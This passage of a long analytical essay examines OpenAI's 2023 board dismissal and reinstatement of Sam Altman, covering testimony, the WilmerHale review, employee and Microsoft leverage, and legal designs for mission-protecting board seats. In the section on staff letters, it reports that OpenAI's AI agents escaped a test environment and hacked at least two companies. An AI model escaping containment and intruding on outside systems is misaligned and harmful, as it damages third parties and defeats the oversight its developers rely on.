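Other evidence came from the directors' own dealings with Altman. Toner testified that the decision arose from a "pattern of behavior" rather than any one act, though she said Sutskever had started the process by approaching her. Murati said her complaints were "completely management related". *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a list that Murati wrote in September 2022 and apparently gave to Altman. In it, she complained of constant panic, changing priorities, and hearing about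 his concerns from other people.

### Disputes over who sat on the board

The testimony about board seats helps explain why the directors were so afraid of warning Altman. In deposition extracts that Heath published, Toner said D'Angelo took his duties more seriously after OpenAI showed the board GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. The directors had discussed conflicts of interest in some detail and agreed that close involvement with a company training its own frontier models was too great a conflict for a director. D'Angelo's chat platform, Poe, ran on models trained by other companies.

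In April 2023, Altman nevertheless emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict had become too large and that he seemed to need to step down. When Toner replied that D'Angelo didn't meet the agreed test, Brockman argued instead that having him as both a customer and a director caused confusion inside the company. Altman agreed to talk to D'Angelo about that, but Toner later learned that Altman had only told him he disliked Poe's use of models from Anthropic, a competitor. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to remove an active director.

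Altman could reasonably object to a director whose product sold access to a rival's models, and outside critics have since made a similar point. But it counts against him that the reasons changed and that he didn't have the conversation he had promised, if Toner remembers it correctly.

The board then came close to losing Toner. In October 2023 she published a research paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed her leaving with Altman and, at least at one point, supported it. Removing a director took four votes out of six. If Brockman sided with Altman, as he usually did, the two of them and Sutskever would have had three votes and needed McCauley or D'Angelo for the fourth. A false report that McCauley wanted Toner gone therefore misrepresented a vote that could have been decisive. In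 March 2024 Altman apologised and said he should have handled his dispute with a former director with more grace and care, but he did not say that he had misquoted anyone.

Another of Toner's examples is weaker. She testified that Altman had proposed giving several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to Will Hurd's election campaign while still expecting Hurd to return to the board, which she called a sign of "total disregard for the board's independence". But Altman let the directors do their job by raising the plan with them and dropping it when McCauley, D'Angelo and Toner told him it was inappropriate.

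The testimony also covers the long dispute over the board's empty seats. OpenAI considered four AI safety researchers as directors: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner said that Altman generally proposed people from commercial startups, and that he contributed "significantly" to the deadlock. He was entitled to prefer other candidates, so the delay is weak evidence about his honesty. It mattered to the directors because it kept them from adding colleagues who could judge the safety claims they were hearing.

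### What WilmerHale found

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board, and Taylor and Summers oversaw its work. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the dismissal followed a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between the old board and Altman. Worries about unsafe or insecure products had not caused it, and neither had the speed of OpenAI's work, the state of its finances, or what it had told customers, investors and partners. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

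WilmerHale also criticised the board for removing Altman on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond.

The review's wording does not clear Altman, though people often cite it as doing so. It found that his conduct did not require dismissal, but such conduct may still be a good reason for it. The directors had said that they no longer trusted him, not that a rule obliged them to act, and the review's finding that trust had broken down is compatible with their explanation. What OpenAI published doesn't settle whether Altman gave them cause, and it doesn't rule on McCauley's incidents individually.

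The finding on safety and her list can both be right, although they seem harder to reconcile because half the list concerns safety reviews. The directors complained that Altman had told them things about the reviews that weren't true, which could alarm them even if they didn't think GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. Toner testified that there was no clear-cut way to test for safety because making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry". If she is right, outside directors depend heavily on honest reports of which checks took place, so a chief executive's candour about safety reviews matters for safety even when the product turns out to be harmless.

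In The Economist, Taylor and Summers rejected the claims that Toner and McCauley had made there in an article arguing for regulation. They cited WilmerHale's review and their own experience, saying they had found Altman forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. Their experience is limited evidence, because a chief executive who has just lost his job over doubts about his candour, and got it back, has every reason to be candid with the people investigating him.

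The reviewers' independence is also in dispute. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had proposed him as a director months earlier. She thought, but was not certain, that Taylor had mentioned knowing Altman for a long time when D'Angelo interviewed him. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but was too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. Robertson and colleagues reported that what worried Zilis most was that the firm had not told the public what really happened, which she put above even the expulsion of the directors who had voted for the dismissal.

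Publishing the full findings would have helped Altman if they supported him. Without them, the allegations came back at the trial. McCauley's testimony added the phrase "toxic culture of lying" to the case, as Atkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*. According to DW, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, put the phrase to Altman in cross-examination, along with testimony from seven former OpenAI officials who said he wasn't trustworthy. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that when Molo said people Altman had done business with had called him a liar, Altman answered, "I have heard people say that."

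### What the board told people

The four directors signed the document dismissing Altman on 16 November 2023, the day before they announced it. The announcement's one substantive sentence said he had not been "consistently candid", which is an accurate summary of what Toner and McCauley have said since. But it made this serious accusation without giving an example, so people guessed at reasons ranging from embezzlement to a secret breakthrough.

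Sutskever defended the decision at a staff meeting that Friday. On Saturday, Lightcap told staff in a memo that the board had not acted because of malfeasance. Emmett Shear, the second interim chief executive, then said publicly that the dismissal had not been about a disagreement over safety. Lightcap and Shear were trying to calm people, but they ruled out the reasons that staff might have found most persuasive, and the directors offered no others.

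In its statement on Sunday, the board went a little further, saying that Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". The statement still described no incident that an employee could check. Field reports that Murati wrote to Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this", seemingly referring to that statement.

Meanwhile, the directors were much more open in private. Murati texted Altman early on Monday morning that they had walked her through "all the reasons and the issues with you". She also told him that they didn't care if everyone quit and just didn't want his "hand on agi". This is her summary, sent to Altman during a fight for control, so it may not be fair to the directors. Still, it shows that by Sunday night they were willing to give an executive specific reasons, while some 700 employees had only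 a general phrase.

The directors probably stayed silent partly because they couldn't explain their decision without exposing Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence and whom they had just put in charge. Toner testified that Murati had been "remarkably passive" and had shown no interest in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor. Murati wanted the board to make the decision look legitimate before she would serve as interim chief executive. Toner thought only Murati could have done that, and that Murati didn't realize it.

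Murati disagreed. She testified that the board had not been transparent or followed a process that people could trust, and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Both women have a point, since the directors owed the staff an explanation and Murati was the person best placed to confirm it.

In a meeting after the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever recalls Toner replying that it would be consistent with the mission, and says she put it more directly than that. The staff letter repeated the remark.

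Toner's remark is a defensible reading of OpenAI's documents. The 2018 charter promised that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but he thought November 2023 was "definitely" not one of them.

But the executives were asking why their colleagues should accept losing their jobs and the company, and the abstract purpose of a charity didn't explain why. To make her case, Toner needed to say what Altman had done that was worse for the mission than OpenAI's collapse, and because she didn't, her remark sounded indifferent.

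Sutskever also testified that the directors spoke that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it, and remembered Toner as the most supportive director. He didn't know which side had approached the other first, and the talks soon ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. If his memory is right, the directors were considering a far bigger change than a new chief executive while telling staff very little about Altman's removal.

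### Was secrecy a mistake?

The board had strong reasons not to warn Altman. By Toner's and McCauley's accounts, over the previous seven months he had looked for a pretext to remove one independent director and had misrepresented another's views about removing a third. Toner said in her 2024 interview that the directors expected him to do everything in his power to stop them once he suspected anything, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers. They also needed all four of their votes, and Sutskever, who had wanted Altman removed for a year, changed sides within three days of the announcement. With three days' warning, Altman might well have prevented the vote.

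WilmerHale objected that Altman never got a chance to respond. That objection is serious, because some of the allegations were second-hand and he might have been able to disprove them. The directors could have suspended him while a law firm investigated. That would have needed the same four votes and could have been just as sudden, but it would have given staff a reason to wait for the result. It would also have given Altman weeks to organise his supporters while he could still formally return to his job, and staff who did not accept his firing might not have waited for an inquiry either.

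The arguments for surprise no longer applied once the board announced the removal, because Altman then knew. After that, silence protected the directors only from lawsuits and from embarrassing Murati, and it lost them the staff's support. Toner has complained that employees heard they had only two options, Altman's return with a new board or the company's destruction. She thinks that was false, but the directors had not described a third option in any detail. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way", which may be why the directors prepared so little for their reaction.

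The same reasoning applies to the board's secrecy toward Microsoft. Nadella worked closely with Altman and might have warned him, so giving Microsoft a day's notice would have been risky. The board avoided that risk by giving Microsoft one minute's notice and no reasons, but it could also have avoided it by phoning with a full explanation as the announcement went out. Microsoft could still have backed Altman, but it would have known what the directors alleged.

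### Preparing for a dismissal

Ordinary advice to boards covers most of what WilmerHale criticised. US law and stock exchange rules require listed companies to follow some of that advice. OpenAI was not listed, so its directors would have had to adopt these practices on their own initiative.

The directors could have started by keeping their own written record. A director who suspects that a chief executive is misleading the board should note each statement, when he made it and who heard it, then ask him in writing to correct any that prove false. The directors had first-hand knowledge of the startup fund, the ChatGPT launch and the claim about the three GPT-4 enhancements. A few pages on those would have been harder to attack than 52 pages of mostly borrowed screenshots. The staff would still have revolted, since nobody would have shown them the record. But the directors would have had solid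 evidence to give Shear and, later, WilmerHale, and the argument over whether they had good reasons might have ended sooner.

The directors also needed lawyers who answered only to them. Sarbanes-Oxley, the 2002 US law on corporate accounting, lets a listed company's audit committee hire its own advisers at the company's expense. Toner's remark about lawyers suggests that OpenAI's directors had some legal advice. But *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that after the dismissal, a company lawyer tried to pressure her with what she called an "intimidation" tactic. By her account, he argued that the directors would breach their fiduciary duties if the company fell apart.

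Independent lawyers could have answered that and, before the vote, interviewed the witnesses named in Sutskever's memo under confidentiality. This would have improved the decision but probably wouldn't have made it more likely to last. Lawyers tend to advise saying as little as possible about a dismissed executive, so more legal advice might have produced a vaguer announcement.

Regular access to staff without the chief executive present might have mattered more, because it would have changed what the directors knew a year earlier. The New York Stock Exchange requires outside directors of listed companies to meet regularly without management, and Sarbanes-Oxley requires a confidential channel for complaints about accounting. An AI company's board would want similar arrangements for safety, with regular meetings between directors and the heads of research, safety and legal.

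Sutskever testified that he had not interacted with Toner or McCauley very often in 2023. He saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met, and he didn't think Toner came to every meeting in person. Murati had written down her complaints about Altman by September 2022. If the directors had been meeting her regularly, they might have been able to demand changes before Altman's job was at stake. That might have avoided the crisis, but it might also have changed nothing, since Sutskever thought the larger board of that time was too friendly to Altman to act, and executives who fear retaliation don't always speak freely in meetings their boss knows about.

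The biggest gap during the five days was in the succession plan. The directors had planned for a successor, as New York Stock Exchange rules would have required, but they hadn't secured Murati's public support. She was respected, knew the evidence first-hand and could have told staff that the complaints were partly hers. Had she done so on Friday afternoon, many employees would have had to choose between two leaders they trusted. The directors should have asked her beforehand whether she would say it. If she had agreed, they would have had a real chance of succeeding. If she had refused, they could have found another successor or postponed the vote. Asking her would have risked a leak, but they had to tell her about the dismissal in advance anyway.

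Finally, the directors needed two prepared statements, one for staff and one for Microsoft, and someone ready to answer questions. The statements could have listed three or four incidents the directors had witnessed themselves, said what the board was not alleging, and explained who would run the company and what would happen to the pending share sale. Factual errors would have exposed the directors to a defamation claim, which is another reason to keep the record and have lawyers check it.

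The board could have prepared a list of incidents more easily than anything else it failed to prepare, and the lack of one did the most visible damage. A list would probably have persuaded some employees to hold off signing the letter, but the share sale and the jobs at Microsoft would still have given them reasons to sign. Whether it would have persuaded enough of them also depends on Murati. If she had declined to confirm the incidents, staff would have had to choose between the word of directors they hardly knew and that of a chief executive they worked for.

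## The leverage of employees, investors and Microsoft

OpenAI's directors made mistakes, but they were also up against people who could take the company apart without a vote. No employee, investor or partner had formal authority over the board, yet together they got Sam Altman reinstated within five days. The usual explanation rests on four premises:

1. The board could lawfully dismiss Altman.
2. OpenAI's value, both to investors and to its mission, lay in its staff, computing power and capital.
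3. The people who supplied these could leave or withhold them, and could do so together.
4. The directors would sooner take Altman back than keep control of whatever remained.

If all four conditions hold, staff, investors and Microsoft could undo the dismissal without a vote. Hardly anyone disputes that the board had the power to dismiss Altman. The rest depends on what leverage each group had and how far it would have gone in using it.

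A threat to leave only works if the directors care whether the employees stay. A charity's directors might decide that having no OpenAI was better than having a badly run one, and Helen Toner's remark to the executives suggests she was willing to consider that.

### Employees' units and the share sale

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, which gave them a share of the for-profit company's future profits but no vote. According to Best of AI's summary of a Business Insider report, base salaries typically started at $300,000 and came with equity worth $2 million over four years.

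OpenAI's staff could not easily turn their units into cash. The company had no profits to share out and the units had no public market, so staff mostly had to wait for a tender offer, in which outside investors buy from employees at a set price. Fortune (2023) reported that a tender offer in April 2023 had valued OpenAI at $29 billion. The next one, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, valued it at $86 billion and was due to close at the start of December, about two weeks after the board dismissed Altman. An employee whose units were worth $1 million at the April price stood to get nearly $3 million for them.

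Thrive hadn't yet wired the money. Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman, while the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Thrive was pressing ahead, assuming he would return. Either way, employees had a strong reason to want him back within two weeks. The sale closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter.

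The directors acted when their staff had the most to lose, though the timing wasn't obviously a blunder. They might have done better to wait until the staff had been paid for their shares. But Thrive would then have bought those shares at an $86 billion valuation while the directors were secretly planning to remove the chief executive, and it could have accused them of deceiving it. Waiting would also have given Sutskever, whose vote they needed, a few more weeks to change his mind.

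### Microsoft's computers, licence and job offer

OpenAI could hardly work without Microsoft. Satya Nadella testified that Microsoft had provided it with custom-built supercomputers, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). *Amoral Drift* reports that a few months before the crisis, Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its access to servers.

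Microsoft also held an exclusive licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI could still sell its own. During the crisis, Nadella said publicly that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Field and Lopatto (2026) reported that he told the jury "below" meant computing power, "above" meant products such as Microsoft's assistant Copilot, and "around" meant the interface through which other companies' software uses the models. He wanted to reassure people who had been asking whether everything would crumble if OpenAI disappeared.

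Microsoft's job offer was much more powerful than an ordinary one because staff who moved there would probably have had similar computers and a licence covering much of what they had already built. They could have resumed a good part of their work, leaving OpenAI's directors with the charter but almost no employees.

Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* that Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers drawing up papers for the new company by Saturday 18 November, the day after the dismissal. Nadella testified that he didn't want Altman and his colleagues to set up a separate company, or recruiters to poach the employees. He also said he wanted to help OpenAI's board "get control of their own employees".

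Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees "changed the calculus" for the directors about how best to pursue the mission, because it "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave together. Without the offer, 700 people who wanted to resign would have had to find jobs one by one, and many would have stayed while they looked.

Microsoft could have cut off OpenAI's computing power, but press accounts of the trial mention no threat to do so. That would have hurt Microsoft too, since its products relied on OpenAI's models. A January 2023 memo to its board gave a target return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, and it would have lost most of that return if OpenAI had collapsed. Hiring OpenAI's staff was a much cheaper way to protect its interests, and the directors gave way to its offer to do so.

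### What investors could threaten

OpenAI's other investors had the weakest position because they had no votes and, unlike Microsoft, no computing power to withhold. Thrive, Khosla Ventures and Tiger Global all pressed for Altman's return, according to the South China Morning Post.

Investors discussed suing the board. They would have struggled to win because they had signed agreements that put OpenAI's charter ahead of their returns, but even a weak lawsuit can be expensive and frightening for the directors it names. Some investors also considered writing down the value of their holdings to zero. This accounting change would have taken nothing from OpenAI directly, but it would have made it harder for the company to raise money from anyone else. The South China Morning Post said the move seemed designed to push the board into resigning.

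The investors' most effective threat was to abandon the share sale. The directors had no stake in the sale, but its loss would have cost a lot of money to employees, who could put pressure on the board.

Investors could also refuse to fund OpenAI in future. During the crisis, the law professor Ann Lipton predicted that nobody would again put money into the for-profit side of such a company "without greater oversight power" (Hood, Hudson and Atkinson, 2023, *OpenAI's Unique Setup Led to Governance Debacle, Worker Revolt*). She was partly right, since investors did get better terms when the 2025 restructuring removed the cap on Microsoft's returns. But those terms were mostly financial, and investors went on to value OpenAI at $852 billion although the nonprofit still appoints the directors.

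### Why signing spreads: an illustrative example

About 95 percent of employees eventually signed the staff letter, but they may not have overwhelmingly agreed that the board was wrong. This example uses invented figures to show how the same result could arise among people who disagreed.

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI doesn't know whether the directors were right, and her signature is one of 770. Even if her units are worth $1 million with Altman and nothing without him, and each signature raises the chance of his return by one part in 770, signing adds only about $1,300 to their expected value. She has more reason to care about which side people will remember her taking than about that gain.

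A hypothetical employee deciding whether to sign the letter would lose the equivalent of $30,000 in standing and prospects if Altman returned and people knew she hadn't signed. She would lose the equivalent of $20,000 if the board won and people knew she had. She treats the share of colleagues who have already signed as the probability that Altman returns.

| Colleagues who have signed | Expected cost of not signing | Expected cost of signing | Does she sign? |
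|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3,000 | $18,000 | No |
| 30% | $9,000 | $14,000 | No |
| 40% | $12,000 | $12,000 | Could go either way |
| 60% | $18,000 | $8,000 | Yes |
| 90% | $27,000 | $2,000 | Yes |

She changes her mind without learning anything about Altman's honesty.

Now suppose the rest of the staff differ in their sympathies. Twenty-five percent are devoted to Altman and sign at once. Another 20 percent lean towards him and sign once a fifth of the staff have. Thirty percent are as unsure as the engineer and wait for two fifths. Twenty percent lean towards the board and wait for three fifths, and the last 5 percent never sign. The share of staff who have signed rises from 25 to 45 to 75 to 95 percent, although only 45 percent favoured Altman to begin with.

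If the employees who leaned towards Altman had waited for 30 percent of staff to sign instead of 20, the letter would have stopped at 25 percent. A modest loss of confidence in him would have been enough to make them wait, and the directors might have caused it by describing a few specific incidents. This is the best reason to think that the board's silence mattered, even though nearly everyone eventually signed.

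Employees could also easily have mistaken two of the signatures on the letter for judgements about Altman's conduct. Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever had supplied much of the case against him, so an engineer who saw their names might have concluded that the case was weak. But Sutskever told the court that he reversed himself because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called it "a Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt. Murati's reason was similar.

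Some features of the real episode fit the example. Signatures and sympathies were easy to see. Many employees posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on X, and Altman replied to several of them with heart emojis. The number of signatures also rose during Monday, from about 500 in City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns* to more than 700, but this is weaker evidence because any letter gathers names as more people see it.

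### Whether staff meant it, and why they signed

Many who signed the letter probably didn't want to go to Microsoft. Wccftech relayed a Business Insider report in which a former employee called the threat a bluff. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), drawing on the same report, said staff thought Microsoft was bureaucratic and feared losing money by moving. Microsoft had verbally promised to match their pay, but some doubted that it would. Microsoft's own employees, who had been through layoffs and a salary freeze, were angry about the offer.

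These accounts all trace back to one report, which appeared after the staff had won, when it was easy to say that they had never meant it. Employees also had other places to go. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) described him and Nadella as leading a "feeding frenzy". Altman could also have started a new company, which Nadella was trying to prevent.

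OpenAI could have been in serious trouble even if far fewer than 95 percent of its staff had left. If a few dozen of its leading researchers had gone with Altman, the rest of the staff would have had much less reason to stay. The directors couldn't find out how many people were bluffing without risking the company, so they had to guess.

The evidence about why people signed is mixed. A researcher quoted by The Guardian said that everyone was united and that, without Altman and Brockman, "there will be no OpenAI left to govern". Other employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified that she signed because she feared that she and her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would be even less committed to safety. She believed Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from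 falling apart. So at least one person signed out of the same concern for safety that some directors were known for.

Staff can also rally behind a dismissed boss even when no huge share sale is at stake. Rebecca Givan, a professor of labour studies, compared OpenAI with Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain whose owners ousted its president, Arthur T. Demoulas, in 2014. Employees and customers protested for several weeks until he got his job back.

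Nobody has published evidence that separates the effects of loyalty, money and peer pressure at OpenAI. Loyalty probably explains who signed first, since almost everyone had units but not everyone rushed to sign. Peer pressure probably explains many of the last signatures. The share sale gave nearly all the staff the same financial interest at the same time, which may be why a revolt that took weeks at Market Basket took one day at OpenAI.

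### What the directors got in return

The directors still had bargaining power because only they could lawfully appoint their successors. Staff and Microsoft could ruin OpenAI, but anyone who wanted to restore the existing company, with its contracts and share sale, needed the directors' agreement.

They used this to get better terms than the letter had offered. D'Angelo stayed, Will Hurd didn't get the seat the staff had suggested for him, and Altman had to accept an investigation and a period off the board.

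Microsoft's influence over the new board is harder to judge, but it seems to have been better at blocking candidates than at getting its own appointed. During the crisis, people familiar with its thinking told reporters that it wanted the old directors gone and OpenAI's governance changed to prevent another such upheaval. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had vetoed some proposed directors and approved others. But Lopatto (2026) reported that of the 14 people Microsoft put forward, only Sue Desmond-Hellmann joined the board, and not until later.

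Microsoft still used its influence to favor business experience. Nadella testified that he had mostly proposed business leaders for the board, and added, "I didn't think the challenge was safety." Microsoft also got a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024 amid antitrust concerns.

Most of the directors' gains were temporary, since Altman was back on the board within four months. The nonprofit kept its formal authority, so a later board could dismiss him again, but its members would know that the first attempt had failed.

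### Amoral drift

*Amoral Drift* places the crisis in a longer debate about why companies abandon their social aims. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the term "amoral drift" in 2017 to describe how this happens at listed companies. In their account, a bidder offers a high price for a company because it plans to raise profits by doing something harmful, such as polluting. Shareholders might prefer a clean company, but each one's decision hardly affects whether the bid succeeds, so few feel responsible for the result and most take the money. Directors who know this adopt the harmful strategy themselves to avoid a takeover.

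OpenAI and Anthropic tried to limit the pressure for profit by weakening their shareholders, but *Amoral Drift* argues that they guarded against the wrong people. AI companies need scarce researchers and enormous amounts of computing, and young ones pay for much of this with claims on future profits. Their employees and suppliers therefore become what the chapter calls "superstakeholders", who want higher profits as much as any investor does but can also cripple the company by leaving. The chapter suggests, while acknowledging that this is speculative, that profit-driven staff and Microsoft overpowered an OpenAI board designed to resist shareholders.

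This explains why the board was so weak despite being so well protected. It also resembles the signing example, in which each person can take the profitable side because one signature hardly matters.

The word "amoral" is stronger than the evidence supports, though. It implies that bringing Altman back meant choosing profit over the mission, but OpenAI's staff didn't know enough about the directors' reasons to make that choice knowingly. Some of them, like Campbell, thought his return would serve the mission. And having equity doesn't by itself show that someone signed because of it.

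The proposed remedies are also limited. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety goals and fewer if accidents happened. The chapter prefers that an outside referee, similar to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, measure safety rather than the board, which might itself drift. Shares like these usually pay out after three years, but some dangers might take decades to appear.

Another idea is to borrow money and pay staff and suppliers more in cash. Under one kind of bond, the company wouldn't have to repay lenders if it met its social goals. Under another, cheap debt would turn into equity if the founders abandoned the mission, which would dilute everyone else's stake. Both bonds would make profit-seeking expensive for the people who might demand it, but they depend on lenders who will accept low returns for the sake of a mission. According to the chapter, there are probably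 too few such lenders.

Either remedy would have helped OpenAI's directors in November 2023 by making the share sale matter less, but it would not have stopped Microsoft from offering jobs or weakened employees' loyalty to Altman. A company that paid its researchers in less valuable shares might also lose them to competitors long before any crisis.

### When staff press for caution

Employees can use the same leverage to push for safety, and some have tried. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to silence or punish people who raised criticisms about risks. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent organisation, and for protection for people who went public after other channels had failed.

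Six of the thirteen signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Half a year earlier, about 95 percent of the company's staff had openly signed a letter against their own board. That letter supported the man who was likely to be their boss again, while the letter about warnings criticised the signatories' employers. Until that spring, OpenAI's exit agreements had also threatened to take away departing employees' units if they didn't promise not to disparage the company. The engineer in the example would therefore lose nothing by staying silent and might lose a lot by signing, so seeing a few colleagues sign wouldn't persuade her.

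Later letters attracted many more people. In February 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their companies to join Anthropic in refusing to let the US military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. The signatories wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported. The dispute continued at Google, where more than 600 staff demanded in April that the company reject a deal for classified military work, Fortune (2026) reported.

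The largest of these letters, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July 2026 and asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

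SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories at launch, all from companies building frontier models. The number had passed 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, 2026) and reached 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and Sutskever, who now runs a rival company.

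The open letter is good evidence that concern about AI risk is widespread among people who hold large stakes in AI companies, which counts against the simplest version of the amoral drift argument. But the signatories gave up very little. They didn't ask their own employers to slow down alone or threaten to resign. OpenAI also supported the idea, in a statement quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, so nobody there had to choose between the letter and the chief executive. The 1,324 signatories from the whole industry are also few compared with the roughly 4,500 people OpenAI alone employs.

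A board that dismissed a chief executive over safety would be asking much more of its staff, who would have to accept a real loss, at least for a while, on the word of directors they might hardly know. They might do so if they had seen the danger for themselves, as OpenAI's staff did when its agents attacked other companies. In November 2023, the directors' complaints were about what Altman had told them in private, which almost none of the staff had heard.

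## Legal backing for seats meant to protect a mission

Staff and suppliers can undo a board's decision without any legal right to do so. But legal rights determine much in advance, including whether a director still has her seat when a dispute starts and whether she can go to court. Legal backing consists of several separate rights, and a seat can have some and lack others.

### What a seat needs

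- Appointment: whoever fills a seat can choose someone who cares about the mission. That gives no hold over what she does afterwards, and a right to name one director doesn't include a right to name the next.
- Removal: if only her fellow guardians can remove a director, she can oppose the chief executive without losing her seat. She may still lose it to a term limit or a new eligibility rule, or resign under pressure.
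- Amendment: anyone who can rewrite the rules can take away all the other rights. They may not need to be so blunt, since adding seats to a board weakens the existing ones.
- Information: a right to see documents and question staff helps a director find out what is going on. It helps much less if people avoid writing things down.
- Budget and counsel: with her own money and lawyers, a director doesn't have to ask the company for advice on how to oppose the company.
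- Veto: a director or body with a veto can stop certain decisions. It can't make the company do anything, and it covers only the decisions that the drafters thought of.
- Enforcement: somebody must be able to go to court when the company ignores the other rights. If only the company can sue, and the people breaking the promise control the company, nobody will.

### Contracts, charters, shares, trusts and nonprofits

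A company can set out these rights in at least five ways. A contract is the most flexible, because the parties can agree to almost anything. But people who didn't sign it usually can't enforce it, and a party that breaks it may only have to pay damages.

A provision in the company's charter, its founding document, binds the company and outranks its bylaws, but the board and shareholders can usually amend it together. A charter that commits a company to a public benefit protects directors who want to put the mission first more than it constrains those who don't. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, note that Delaware law gives the intended beneficiaries no right to sue a public benefit corporation's directors. While the company is unlisted, only shareholders with at least 2 percent of the shares can challenge how the directors balanced their duties.

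A recent Delaware ruling also gives directors more freedom but does not require them to use it. Directors selling control of a public benefit corporation are exempt from the usual duty to get shareholders the best price, according to Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties* (2026).

A company can create a special class of shares, owned by a single holder, that carries the power to elect and remove a set number of directors. Changing those rights usually requires the holder's consent. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects its directors this way. Such shares don't by themselves give the holder information, money or lawyers.

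A trust gives power to trustees who are entirely separate from the company and normally choose their own successors. A trust set up for a purpose has no human beneficiary to complain if the trustees neglect that purpose, so the drafters have to name someone who can. Under nonprofit control, a charity controls the company and a state attorney general oversees the charity. This arrangement is hard for investors to undo, but it depends on officials who have many other duties.

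| Form | Who can fill the seats | How the arrangement can end | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Whoever the parties agree on | The parties agree to change it, or one breaks it and pays | The parties, and anyone they name |
| Charter provision | Shareholders, unless the charter gives the right to someone else | A vote of the board and shareholders | Shareholders, sometimes only large ones |
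| Special share class | The holder of the shares | Usually a vote that includes the holder | The holder |
| Trust | Trustees, who choose their successors | Whatever the trust document allows | Whoever the document names |
| Nonprofit control | The nonprofit's directors, who choose their successors | In practice, with the attorney general's agreement | The attorney general |

### The seat that came with a grant

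Holden Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board carried almost none of these rights. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) describes a recommended grant of $30 million, or $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. The foundation wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership".

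The three years applied to the money, and Open Philanthropy gave no length for the seat. It also described no protection against removal and claimed no right to name Karnofsky's successor. It may have had private terms, but it was candid about much else, including that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, and was engaged to Amodei's sister.

Open Philanthropy had financial leverage because it planned an in-depth review after three years to decide whether to renew the grant. That leverage soon mattered little, because Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, a hundred times what the foundation was paying each year.

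Karnofsky's share of the vote shrank too. When Musk left in February 2018, OpenAI listed four board members, including Karnofsky. By 2020 the board had eight, which cut his share from a quarter to an eighth even though his seat had not changed.

He stayed until autumn 2021, well after the grant should have run out, so OpenAI's other directors evidently didn't think his seat expired with the money. But they could have removed him at any time, and they had the right to choose his successor when he resigned. Toner, who may have replaced him, held her seat because OpenAI's directors had elected her.

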